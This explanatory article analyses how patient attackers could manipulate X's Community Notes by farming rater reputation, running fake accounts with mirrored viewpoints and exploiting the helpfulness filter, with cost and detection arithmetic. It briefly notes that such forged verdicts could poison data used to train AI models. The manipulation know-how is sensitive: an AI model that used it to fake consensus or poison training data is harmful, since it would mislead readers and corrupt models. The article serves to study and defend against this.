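# Slow manipulation of always-on crowd rating systems through farmed reputation

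## How always-on crowd ratings work and what makes an attack slow

A crowd rating system combines many people's judgements of an item, such as a restaurant, a product or a factual claim, into one verdict. An always-on system accepts ratings at any hour and keeps recomputing its verdicts as they come in. Some of these systems give more weight to raters with a good record, or use a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that rewards items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Designers add these features partly to make the system harder to take over. But both features depend on an account's past behavior, so someone willing to wait can build up the history an account needs to gain influence.

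Community Notes lets users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) attach short corrections or context, called notes, to misleading posts. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. It is the crowd rating system that outsiders can study most closely, because X publishes both the scoring code and the ratings, so anyone can rerun the calculation. Meta runs a closed-source version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar features.

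### From proposal to display

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person needs at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules to join Community Notes. X reviews applications periodically. Newcomers can only rate notes until their "rating impact" reaches 5, when they can also write them. Rating impact rises when a person's ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. A related score, rater reputation, determines whether an account's ratings count in the final round of scoring. Under the simpler rule in Meta's *Community Notes*, a contributor must submit ten ratings before any of them count.

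A contributor who has earned writing rights can propose a note on any post. Other contributors then rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and they mostly choose which notes to rate.

The hard part is turning those ratings into a decision. An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a threshold that any large enough faction or group of fake accounts could meet. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier research that had found this rule open to coordinated abuse. Wojcik and colleagues replaced it with a bridging algorithm, which is still the core of the system. X's *Introduction* to the programme says that Community Notes "doesn't work by majority rules".

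### The scoring model

The algorithm tries to predict every rating that every contributor has given, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Its formula is:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean captures how generous contributors are overall, and the rater intercept captures how much more or less generous a particular contributor is. The rater factor is a single number for the contributor's viewpoint, and the note factor is the matching number for the note. Their product is positive when they have the same sign, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when their signs differ, which lowers it. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who agreed with whom in the past, and the axis it finds usually corresponds to political orientation. The note intercept is the part of a note's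 approval that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains, and X uses it as the note's score.

X's software fits all these numbers together, choosing the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes an hourly refit over roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. The fit also penalizes every number for its distance from zero, and the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). This difference produces much of the bridging. Where shared viewpoint can explain a note's support, attributing the support to viewpoint adds less penalty than raising the note's intercept, so the intercept reflects only the remaining support.

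A note qualifies for display when its intercept is at least 0.40, its note factor is between −0.5 and 0.5 (so that it does not lean too heavily to one side), and it has at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero. Further checks against abuse also apply.

Many "helpful" ratings are not enough on their own to get a note displayed, as a small example shows. Suppose a hundred contributors, all with a rater factor of +0.4, rate a note "helpful", and nobody else rates it. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that if the raters' own numbers stay fixed, scoring one note amounts to fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each point's horizontal position is the rater factor, and its height is the rating minus what general generosity already explains. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is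 the note intercept.

Selvam and colleagues take 0.17 as the global mean and 0.17 as the typical rater intercept, so each "helpful" rating sits at 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. All hundred ratings fall on the same point. A flat line at 0.66 would pass through it, and so would a steep line that crosses the centre much lower. The best fit is steep because the model penalises the line's height at the centre (the note intercept) more than its slope (the note factor). Laprevotte calculates that the intercept penalty has the effect of adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. With a penalty of that strength, the note intercept is about 0.35 and the note factor about 0.70, so the note stays hidden. Recruiting another thousand supporters with the same viewpoint would not change that, because the intercept levels off just under 0.37.

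Now suppose only twenty people rate the note "helpful", ten with a factor of +0.4 and ten with −0.4. Tilting the line would improve the fit for one cluster but worsen it for the other, so the slope is zero and only the intercept can fit the ratings. The intercept is 0.66 × 20 / (20 + 9), or about 0.46, which clears the threshold. Seven people on each side would have been just enough to clear it.

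If the hundred one-sided supporters had sat slightly nearer the centre, at +0.3, the intercept would have reached about 0.43 and the note would have passed the main test. But the other display conditions would still have kept it hidden, either for its note factor of about 0.64 or for its lack of any support from the other side.

The arithmetic can't show whether the two clusters of ten are really two groups of people, because a rater factor only summarizes past ratings.

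### Provisional verdicts with a short life

According to Laprevotte, X publishes only 9% of notes. A published note can still lose its status, because each hourly refit includes new ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. X permanently locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written.

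"Always-on" describes the programme and its accounts rather than any individual note, which is open for two weeks. The ratings an account gave last year are still in the matrix and still help determine its rater factor, long after the notes it rated have locked, so the accounts are a patient attacker's lasting asset.

These verdicts could also be used to shape AI systems. A developer who wants written rules or learned standards for how a system should behave (AI norms, for short) could take them from what a diverse crowd approves, or train a model to predict that approval. A bridging score looks like an attractive source because it filters out popularity that comes from only one faction. Raters on X already judge AI output. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 AI accounts enrolled to write notes, and their notes go through the same human ratings as everyone else's.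 Forging the agreement behind one verdict puts a bad note on one post, but if a developer has trained a model on many such verdicts, the forgery can also affect its answers to people who have never seen a Community Note.

### Fast attacks

All of this assumes that raters are more or less independent. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has warned that this assumption may not hold where malicious actors have repeatedly shown that they can coordinate large numbers of accounts. It listed a history of such networks among the reasons to leave a country out of Meta's programme.

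Coordination takes several forms, which can overlap. Brigading is a sudden rush of ratings by a group on one item, often after an open call; the participants may all be real people with sincere opinions. In a Sybil attack, one actor controls many accounts and poses as many people. A sleeper account acts normally for a long time before its owner uses it in an attack. Reputation farming is behaving well to gain rating power to misuse later. One person could combine the last three by running fifty accounts, having them rate sensibly for a year to build standing, and then using them all to attack one note.

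Brigading is the easiest attack to see. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University documented a clear case in June 2025, in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers and an account of the same name on X, had posted a claim about former First Lady Jacqueline Kennedy. A note disputing the claim appeared the same day and reached "helpful" status about three hours later. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful". After about a day, the note went back to "needs more ratings". The Tow Center found at least twenty other times that this channel or another, The General, made similar appeals about notes on its own posts.

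The episode is firm evidence that people attempt this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence that it works. The attack may have succeeded, but the Kennedy note could also have disappeared without any help from Telegram, as nearly a third of displayed notes do. Chuai and colleagues also found that displaying a note sets off a sharp rise in ratings, and that contributors whose views differ from the note writer's turn more negative once it is up. Only subscribers already enrolled as contributors could have rated the note, and CJR does not report how many there were.

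The Kennedy note also shows how easy a fast attack is to spot. The organisers appealed for ratings in public, in wording so regular that a keyword search for "please rate this community note" found examples. A rush of ratings can also be visible in their timing. In March 2025 X added the burstiness of ratings to a model that predicts whether a note about to be displayed will soon lose its status. Every such note waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and a doubtful one can wait up to 180. This delay applies before display, so it would not have helped the Kennedy note once that note was up. A three-hour wait is a sensible defence against a crowd that arrives all at once, but it does not stop someone who started preparing six months earlier.

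### What changes when the system never closes

In a scheduled consultation, by comparison, the calendar constrains everyone, including attackers. Suppose a regulator accepts comments for sixty days and then weighs them. An attacker must have accounts ready before the window closes and gets roughly one attempt. By the time the attacker can learn from the result how the regulator counted the submissions, it is too late to use that knowledge. The regulator can also hold back the result while it examines the whole batch. Consultations are still vulnerable, because a flood of forged comments on the last evening leaves honest participants no time to respond.

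In an always-on system, the attacker chooses when to act. On X, the two-week lock on a note's status means that an attack on any one note has to be quick, so only the preparation is slow. The attacker can hold the accounts ready for an election, a war or a lull in attention, and can also choose when to act within a note's two weeks. Someone who wants to influence readers would act early, while the post is still spreading, and would then have to withstand the extra ratings that a note attracts once it is displayed. Someone who wants to corrupt a dataset built from final statuses has less reason to hurry, and might do just as well in the last hours before the lock, when the crowd has less time to undo the result.

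The attacker can also learn from trial attacks. X releases its ratings after a 48-hour delay and its code is open, so the attacker can rerun the scorer, estimate where each controlled account stands and see how far a trial push moved a note. Unlike a failed push against a consultation, a failed push here provides information for the next attempt, as long as X does not catch the accounts. The same openness lets independent researchers find weaknesses and propose repairs, which is a good reason to keep it.

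Selvam and colleagues identify account upkeep as the largest expense and estimate it at about $3 a month per account, the price of a cheap prepaid phone plan. Keeping ten accounts for the six months that eligibility requires would cost $180. The attacker can pay this in instalments and stop if they lose interest. The accounts remain usable after the first target, so the cost per manipulated note falls with each further note they manipulate.

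That reuse also helps the defender. An always-on system keeps years of dated ratings for every account, whereas a consultation gives investigators a single batch of submissions, often from participants with no earlier history. A group that repeatedly rates the same targets becomes easier to detect each time, and Selvam and colleagues describe detection methods on X that look for this pattern of shared ratings. The longer record is less useful when the attacker's accounts rarely act together. An account that rates ordinary notes for a year and then joins one coordinated push leaves a single suspicious rating among hundreds of unremarkable ones. If an investigator finds that rating a month later, the note it helped to decide has already locked.

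## How accounts earn rating power and when it pays to misuse it

A patient attacker on X must first get accounts into the programme, then build each account a record good enough for X to count its ratings. X applies a separate test at each step. Passing the first mostly takes time. The second looks stricter, but the way X computes it gives an attacker considerable leeway.

### Getting accounts into the programme

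Besides the six-month wait, the verified phone number and the clean record, an older version of the rules, Birdwatch's *Signing up*, required that the number come from a trusted US carrier and that no other contributor account use it. The carrier rule dates from the programme's start in the US, and Mohammadi and colleagues report that X now offers Community Notes in more than 60 countries. The rule against sharing a number matters more for a Sybil attack, because without it a single phone could be used to register fifty raters.

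Sources differ on what the six-month rule requires. Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as six months of activity, but an X representative, whose testimony to Canadian members of parliament appears on openparliament.ca, mentioned only having an account for that long. If age alone is enough, an attacker can register accounts, leave them idle and come back half a year later. The representative also said that X admits new contributors every week in "a fair and randomized process". Because admission is random, the attacker can't choose when a particular account gets in, so someone who needs ten raters by an election has reason to apply early and with more than ten accounts. Random admission does not distinguish attackers who are willing to wait from honest applicants.

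Contributors start with a Rating Impact of zero and must reach 5 before they can write notes, as Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* explained in 2022. They can also lose that right. X stops a contributor from submitting notes when at least three of their last five ended up "not helpful", according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). These rules guard against bad notes, but they don't hinder an attacker who only wants to vote on other people's notes.

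### The score that decides whether a rating counts

X scores notes in more than one round, and after the first it uses only ratings from contributors who pass a filter. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* sets out the conditions. An account needs at least ten ratings on notes that have five or more ratings each, at least one "valid" rating, and a rater helpfulness score of 0.66 or higher. The formula is:

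rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings the account has made, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of times the account rated a note "helpful" when other raters had overwhelmingly marked it as harassment or abuse.

A rating is valid only if the rater submitted it before they could have known the note's result. They must submit it within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X releases the rating data after that, and before the note's status first changes from "needs more ratings". The note must also end up "helpful" or "not helpful", because otherwise there is no result to compare the rating with. Without the timing rules, anyone could quickly build a perfect record by rating old notes to match their labels.

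Contributors who have written notes must also have at least five "helpful" notes for every "not helpful" one, and their notes must have an average score of at least 0.05. Contributors with no rated notes of their own are exempt, so an attacker does best to never have farmed accounts write notes.

Accounts scoring 0.67 and 0.99 both pass the filter and get their ratings into the later round, where the higher score adds no influence. A higher score does let an account submit more mismatched ratings before it fails. For example, an account with 36 matches in 40 valid ratings scores 0.90. Its owner can add 14 mismatched ratings and still pass, because 36/54 is about 0.667. A fifteenth lowers the score to 36/55, or about 0.655, and the account fails.

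An account with s matches in t ratings is allowed s/0.66 − t further mismatches, rounded down. A record of 40 out of 40 allows 20, and 30 out of 40 allows five. Each new match allows about half a mismatch more, so an attacker doesn't need to build up a surplus of matches first and can get one valid rating in three wrong indefinitely.

The penalty for endorsing abuse is harsher, though an account can recover quickly. One such rating takes the same account from 36/40 to 26/40, or 0.65, which is just under the threshold. Two more matches restore it, at 28/42. In Community Notes' published scoring code, the deduction of 10 is a minimum that grows with how strongly raters agreed that the note was abusive. At a deduction of 15, the account would need 16 more matches to recover.

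The 0.66 comes from the 2024 version of the documentation. The published code uses the same ratio but makes the cut-off adjustable, and Laprevotte reports that X has tightened its rating thresholds, so today's figure may be higher. A higher cut-off would still allow the example account some mismatches, eight at 0.75 and five at 0.80.

### Ratings that cost the account nothing

The attacker can do more than the figure of 14 suggests, because most ratings never enter the formula. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of all notes written between January 2021 and January 2025 remained in "needs more ratings". Rating those notes adds nothing to s or t, so the owner of the example account could rate a hundred of them perversely and still have 36 out of 40.

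Suppose a group of farmed accounts rates an accurate note "not helpful" in its first few hours. If the note still ends up "helpful", each account uses up one of its allowed mismatches. If the note never gets a final verdict, the attack has succeeded and the accounts lose nothing. Successfully promoting a bad note benefits them even more, because every account that rated it "helpful" before it went up records a match. This happens because the score compares ratings with a verdict that the attackers helped to produce.

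X leaves a rating out of the rater's record if it is submitted on the third day or after the note has gone on display. Community Notes states that a rating affects a note's status equally whether or not it is valid, so these late ratings still count toward the status. The rule stops people from improving their records by copying known answers, but it also lets them vote against those answers without hurting their records.

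The Telegram subscribers who targeted the Kennedy note were in this position because they voted after it was displayed. Those enrolled as contributors risked nothing in their helpfulness scores, even if the push failed. The exception is when a note flips between "helpful" and "not helpful", which makes ratings from before the latest flip valid. An attacker who forces such a flip within the first 48 hours collects matches, because they voted for the new verdict.

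The shortage of final verdicts does slow farming. Only 12.3% of notes in that period got one, so a contributor rating fresh notes at random would need about 325 ratings, or a little under two a day for six months, to collect 40 valid ones. The real number is probably lower, because notes that attract many raters are also more likely to reach a verdict, and a farmer can pick subjects where people tend to agree. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that in the months after Twitter introduced Rating Impact, the first note ended up "helpful" on 19.9% of posts about uncontroversial topics and 12.6% of posts about controversial ones.

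Guessing right is not very hard either. The figures from Mohammadi and colleagues imply that 8.3% of notes ended as "helpful" and 4.0% as "not helpful". Someone who clicked "helpful" on every new note without reading any would match the final status about 67% of the time if they picked notes evenly, just above the 0.66 threshold. Such a rater would sooner or later endorse an abusive note, though, and the scoring model would attribute much of the approval to the rater's general generosity. Even so, a farmer who does read the notes should have little trouble reaching the threshold.

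In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the filter removed consistently bad raters when they were few, but stopped working once they made up about 12% of the pool. These raters behaved badly from the start, without first trying to build a good reputation.

### Dues, names and the spending of trust

Economists studied the underlying problem long before Community Notes. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large population of strangers who meet at random, can cooperate or cheat, and can change their names at any time. If everybody trusted newcomers, a cheat could take the gain and return under a new name. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement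 sustains much more cooperation.

X's waiting period, weekly draw and ten-rating minimum are dues in this sense. Because of them, replacing a burned account takes time and work, which deters an attacker who wants many quick, careless attempts. They have much less effect on someone planning one attack with a large gain, who only has to meet them once. Honest volunteers face the same dues without that gain, so raising them far enough to stop a determined attacker would drive off contributors first. Friedman and Resnick also discuss free identifiers that nobody can replace, a remedy closer to the identity checks some platforms use.

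Requiring accounts to earn rating power also assumes that whoever earned it still holds the account. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) studies a market where firms' only asset is their name, and names can be sold without customers seeing the change of owner. It shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If all the buyers were reliable, customers would pay firms with those names so much that unreliable firms would want to buy them too. An established Community Notes account can likewise be sold with its rating history, and other contributors have no way to notice the sale. A buyer can therefore skip the waiting period, and a seller can farm accounts without having any target in mind.

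*Challenges for Robust Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Golbeck, 2009) lists ways people exploit such records, and several fit X closely. A "playbook" is a planned sequence of behaviour, typically honest dealing followed by cheating that relies on the trust earned. "Reputation lag" is the delay between a bad act and the drop in score, during which the cheat can carry on. "Value imbalance" arises when a system gives small and large transactions equal weight, so that a seller can build a good record on pencils and then use it to cheat buyers of laptops. X's formula has this last weakness because it counts a match on a note about an obvious cryptocurrency scam exactly as much as a match on a note about a candidate the day before an election.

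*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested attacks of this sort in a simulated marketplace. Researchers had mostly evaluated trust systems against sellers who cheated at random, but Kerr and Cohen programmed sellers to cheat strategically. Using only sequences of honest and dishonest sales, these sellers profited despite the trust systems. Farming reputation on X is less rewarding, because an honest sale earns the seller money while an honest rating earns the farmer nothing until the attack. But the attack is also harder to notice. A cheated buyer knows that the laptop never arrived and can complain, whereas nobody gets an equally clear signal that a note disappeared because of a false rating.

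One theoretical result favours the defender. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) considered a player who would rather cheat but has a reputation for honesty, facing observers who see only noisy evidence of what the player does. When trust is high, observers put a bad outcome down to bad luck, so cheating does little harm to the player's reputation and the player cheats more. But as bad outcomes accumulate, the observers almost certainly learn in the long run what kind of player they are facing, and the undeserved reputation is lost.

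This theorem describes the long run and doesn't limit how long observers take to learn the truth. An attacker who needs only one election week can finish well before then. The theorem also assumes that observers keep learning from every outcome, but X's formula leaves out late ratings and all ratings on unresolved notes, and a careful attacker would do the damage through those ratings. Someone who looked at every rating would be closer to the observers in the model.

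### What a fake account costs

The best price data cover the first step, getting a new account past phone verification. Most platforms text a code to check that the account has a real phone behind it, and a grey market sells access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of such verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

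University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average verification prices for the year to July 2025. Worldwide, a verification cost about $0.10 for X, $0.08 for Meta and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The average across platforms was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

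When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms block many virtual numbers but can't easily distinguish a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. Even at a 21% success rate, and assuming the vendor charges for failures, a $0.26 verification costs about $1.24 per working account.

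None of these prices is for an account with a Community Notes record. Each is the price of a single code, which is enough only if X never asks for another. An attacker who wants to keep control of the number for a year would pay closer to the $3 a month that Selvam and colleagues allow for a prepaid plan. The Cambridge team reports that smaller vendors resell existing accounts or create and farm them by hand, so Tadelis's market in names exists for social media accounts in general. If vendors sell accounts already admitted to Community Notes, their asking price would be the best available measure of how much X's dues deter attackers.

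Prices also move with demand. In the month before 61 national elections, the average price of a verification rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to the visible phone numbers on messaging apps, which force a campaign to buy local ones. The six-month rule would also keep a Community Notes attacker out of any pre-election spike, because they would have to buy well before it.

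### When the attack pays

The pieces fit into a simple condition. Preparing an attack is worth it if

survival × success × gain > accounts × (set-up cost + monthly upkeep × months of waiting)

Survival is the chance that X does not catch the accounts before the attacker uses them, and success is the chance that the attack then works. The condition slightly overstates the cost, because an attacker stops paying for accounts once X removes them.

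Ten accounts that cost $1 each to set up and $3 a month each to keep would cost $370 over a year, with six months to qualify and six to build a record. Purely for illustration, suppose X has a 5% chance each month of discovering the whole group, and the attack has an even chance of working if the group survives. The group then has about a 54% chance of lasting the year, so the attack pays on average if success is worth more than roughly $1,370. At a 20% monthly chance of discovery, the chance of survival falls to about 7% and the required gain rises to nearly $10,800. Detection therefore matters far more than account costs, since doubling the upkeep would only roughly double the required gain, while the higher detection rate multiplies it by almost eight.

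Holding the same ten accounts for another six months at the 5% rate raises the required gain from $1,370 to about $2,770. Slightly more of that rise comes from the extra upkeep than from the added risk of losing everything. Because the filter is all or nothing, the extra months give the accounts more cover and allow them more mistakes but add no weight to each rating. Once the accounts have passed the filter, the only strong reason to keep waiting is that the right target has not yet appeared. Holding accounts therefore makes more sense before an event with a known date, such as an election, than as an open-ended reserve.

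Reusing the accounts, however, lowers the gain needed from each attack. If they have an 80% chance of surviving each attack undetected, the attacker can use them five times on average, and the gain needed per attack falls to about a fifth of what it would be if the accounts were used once, plus the upkeep between attacks. Successful attacks don't lower the helpfulness score, so the accounts' survival depends on whether X notices the pattern some other way.

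The condition leaves out labour. Ten accounts with 325 ratings each need 3,250 ratings, which take about 27 hours at half a minute each. If people do this work, it could easily cost more than the phones, though software can cut the cost sharply. The number of accounts an attack needs is also uncertain and depends on the target note. That number may be falling, because Laprevotte reports that since late 2025 X has run a second scoring model, after the main one, that publishes notes with fewer ratings. Each farmed account would presumably have more influence when there are fewer honest ratings to outvote.

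Gain is the hardest term to estimate. A company might put a dollar value on keeping a correction off its advertisement, but a government trying to influence an election abroad may not measure its gain in dollars. A few thousand dollars is no obstacle to such an attacker.

### Does the farmer's useful work make up for the harm?

A reasonable counterargument is that farming reputation helps the programme, because the farmer has to rate notes accurately for months to build a record. If X catches the accounts before the farmer misuses them, or the right target never appears, the programme gets the accurate ratings without the manipulation.

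Data from the R Street Institute can be used to put a rough value on that labour. Over seven months, each successful correction took 908 ratings for human-written notes and 304 for AI-written ones. At those rates, the 3,250 ratings from ten farmed accounts would produce about 3.6 to 10.7 corrections. With the survival and success chances used above, an attack causes harm in only about 27% of cases. If a farmed rating were worth as much as an ordinary one, then even at the rate of 908 ratings per correction, the programme would gain more than it lost on average as long as a successful attack did less harm than the value of about 13 average corrections. Suppressing one routine note does less harm than that, but hiding the correction to a false claim about polling places on election day could easily do more, and an attacker who has waited a year will look for that kind of target.

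But a farmed rating is probably much less useful than an ordinary one. The average of 908 includes ratings that settled close cases, whereas a farmer looks for notes whose outcome is easy to predict. Many of those notes would have reached the same verdict without the farmer's rating. If farmed ratings were a tenth as useful, the break-even harm would drop from 13 corrections to little more than one. Farmed ratings can still be useful, though, because the validity rule rewards only ratings made while a note is undecided, and those can help a good note appear sooner. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, compared with less than 10% for notes attached after about 48 hours.

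The deeper problem is that the score rewards agreement with the eventual verdict. A farmer's best strategy is therefore to guess what others will say, and such guesses add little to those people's own opinions. Alimohammadi and colleagues find signs that honest contributors respond to the same incentive. They followed 1,202 people who were active before and after Twitter introduced Rating Impact in September 2022. The correlation between a contributor's inferred agreement with a note's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 before the change to 0.53 afterwards. The share of minority-side contributors' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.

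This evidence is only suggestive. Twitter loosened its definition of "helpful" at around the same time, and Elon Musk took over the company that October, so either change could have affected how people rated. If the finding holds, it weakens the useful-work reply, because a crowd that already leans towards the expected answer gains even less from a farmer who copies that answer. The farmer would also be harder to spot, since a record of safe agreement looks like everybody else's. An honest contributor who disagrees with the final verdict 40% of the time scores 0.60, and X leaves their ratings out.

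Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint and usual generosity, instead of by agreement with the outcome. On Community Notes data, this lowered the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%. A consistent dissenter would keep their influence, and farmers would have less reason to copy the majority. But farmers can also earn weight through consistency, perhaps more easily than through agreement. Each rater's weight would be the inverse of the unexplained variance in their ratings, so a scripted account with a fifth of a typical person's unexplained variance would carry five times the weight.

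## How controlled accounts can imitate agreement between opposed groups

Ten farmed accounts with the same viewpoint can't get a note displayed on X by themselves, however good their records are, because the bridging algorithm attributes their support to their shared viewpoint. To get past it, accounts controlled by one person have to look like people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues studied how hard that is, and they call the result synthetic consensus, meaning apparent agreement between opposed groups produced by a single controller. Three of the seven authors are at Stanford, and the other four work on Community Notes at xAI. X added countermeasures before the paper came out.

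### How an account gets its viewpoint

The algorithm places a contributor in much the same way as it scores a note, by fitting a line to points. Rearranging the scoring formula gives:

rating − global mean − note intercept = rater intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater factor is the slope of the best-fit line on a graph with one point for each note the contributor has rated. Each point's horizontal position is the note factor, and its height is the left-hand side of the equation. A contributor who tends to approve of notes with positive factors and reject notes with negative ones gets an upward slope, and so a positive rater factor, while the opposite habit produces a negative one.

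A note's line has one point from each of its many raters, so a single rater usually has little effect on it. But every point on a contributor's line comes from that contributor, so whoever controls an account controls nearly all the data the algorithm uses to infer the account's viewpoint. Two accounts with mirrored rating histories are assigned viewpoints on opposite sides of zero, even if the same person runs both.

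X can't patch this weakness like a software bug, because a bridging algorithm needs data on who usually disagrees with whom. Community Notes infers this from ratings, which an attacker can fake. Asking contributors for their politics would not help much, since an attacker could lie about that too.

The accounts also keep their positions when the attacker uses them. A note approved by both sides has a factor near zero, which puts it close to the centre of the graph, where points have little effect on a line's slope. Two opposed accounts can therefore agree on such a note and stay almost as far apart as before.

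### Why a few ratings from the other side matter so much

In the earlier example, a hundred contributors at +0.4 rated a note "helpful" and nobody else rated it, which gave it an intercept of about 0.35. One "helpful" rating from an account at −0.4 raises the intercept to just under 0.40, and four raise it to 0.48. Those four ratings also reduce the note factor from 0.70 to 0.37 and meet the minimum of four approvals from the other side. The note then passes all three main display conditions, although one person could control all four new accounts.

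Four accounts at −0.4 are enough here only because nobody on the other side had voted. If ten genuine contributors at −0.4 had rated the note "not helpful", the attacker would need sixteen such accounts. Honest opposition therefore makes agreement much harder to fake, but only on notes that opponents rate.

Accounts without a clear viewpoint can also help an attacker. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalty on factors pulls a new rater towards zero, so the model treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes. When a note's existing raters are evenly balanced, a neutral rater has more effect on the intercept than any other rater. In the one-sided example, eight accounts barely on the negative side of zero would have the same effect as four at −0.4. Placing accounts on opposite sides makes an attack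 more efficient, but it isn't always essential.

Researchers have studied fake rating histories for more than two decades, mostly in systems that recommend films or products. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, added up to 100 fake users to a set of about a million film ratings from 7,463 people. Their strongest attack produced a nineteen-fold increase in how often the promoted films appeared in users' top-40 lists, but one attack meant to make films appear less often had the opposite effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, computed fake users to exploit matrix factorization, the family of methods that includes X's algorithm. They could make these users hard to tell from real ones in a statistical test, though this made the attack slightly less effective. Those attackers could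 insert complete rating histories at once, but an attacker on X has to build them up through live accounts. These accounts can then fake agreement about almost any later note, instead of promoting one product.

### Placing a hundred simulated accounts

Selvam and colleagues used the notes and ratings that X had published from January 2021 to January 2025, a total of 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes. They added 100 simulated accounts with target viewpoints evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5. Each account rated 100 randomly chosen notes as the model predicted a person with that viewpoint would. The researchers then refitted the model to see what viewpoint it assigned to each account.

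The accounts spread from −0.4 to 0.4. They probably missed the outer targets partly because the penalty on factors pulls every account towards zero. Real contributors range from about −1 to 1, so the accounts reached both sides but not the extremes. The 10,000 added ratings made up less than one in 12,000 of all ratings, too few to shift the other contributors' positions noticeably.

To choose these ratings, an attacker needs to know a note's factor and intercept. If the ratings are also meant to build a reputation, the attacker must submit them before X's 48-hour data release, and so has to predict these values for new notes. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this from the note's text alone, ignoring the post and any linked sources. They used notes written up to September 2024 for training and tested the network on 114,976 notes from November 2024 to January 2025.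 Its errors clustered around zero, and its predictions were good enough to place the simulated accounts.

The experiment did not check whether these accounts would also have passed X's reputation filter, but a partisan history would do little to stop them. X has to let honest partisans through because its system looks for agreement between opposed groups, which requires contributors from both sides. The most divisive notes also tend not to reach a final verdict, so ratings on them shape the viewpoint X assigns to an account without affecting its helpfulness score.

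Building a viewpoint doesn't add much time either. At the pace needed to farm a reputation, a little under two ratings a day, an account would make 100 ratings in about eight weeks.

### How many ratings would tip a note

Selvam and colleagues defined a note's manipulation resistance score as the smallest number of extra ratings that would raise its intercept above the display threshold of 0.40. A lower score means an attacker could get the note displayed more easily.

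Trying every combination of ratings would take too long, so they approximated the score one step at a time. They found the single rating that would raise the intercept most, added it, refitted the note's numbers and repeated this until the note crossed the threshold. They did this for every note in the dataset less than two weeks old, because older notes have a locked status. They ran the calculation twice, once using only the viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached and once using the wider range among real contributors.

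The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could lift over the threshold. Each row includes all the notes in the rows above it.

| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts from −0.4 to 0.4 | Accounts from −1 to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| −0.05 ("not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (25th percentile) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

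The paper's abstract leads with 10.7%, the share of below-median notes that an attacker could lift with accounts anywhere in the wider range. The 7.0% figure has better support because it uses only positions that the simulated accounts reached. A longer or more carefully chosen history might move an account further out, but Selvam and colleagues did not test that.

Most of the vulnerable notes lie between the median and the display threshold. If about nine in ten notes score below 0.40, as the published statuses roughly suggest, the narrower range implies that an attacker could lift about half of the notes in that band with fewer than ten ratings. Notes with more ratings are generally harder to move, but many scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 remained vulnerable even with a large number of ratings.

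Fewer than ten ratings could not push any note with an intercept below −0.05 over the threshold. The attack works much better on notes that already have considerable support than on notes that contributors have clearly rejected. This limits the harm, because some notes just under the threshold are accurate and only lack ratings, so displaying them would help readers. But a plausible false note on a divisive subject could also be just under the threshold, and an attacker can choose which notes to push.

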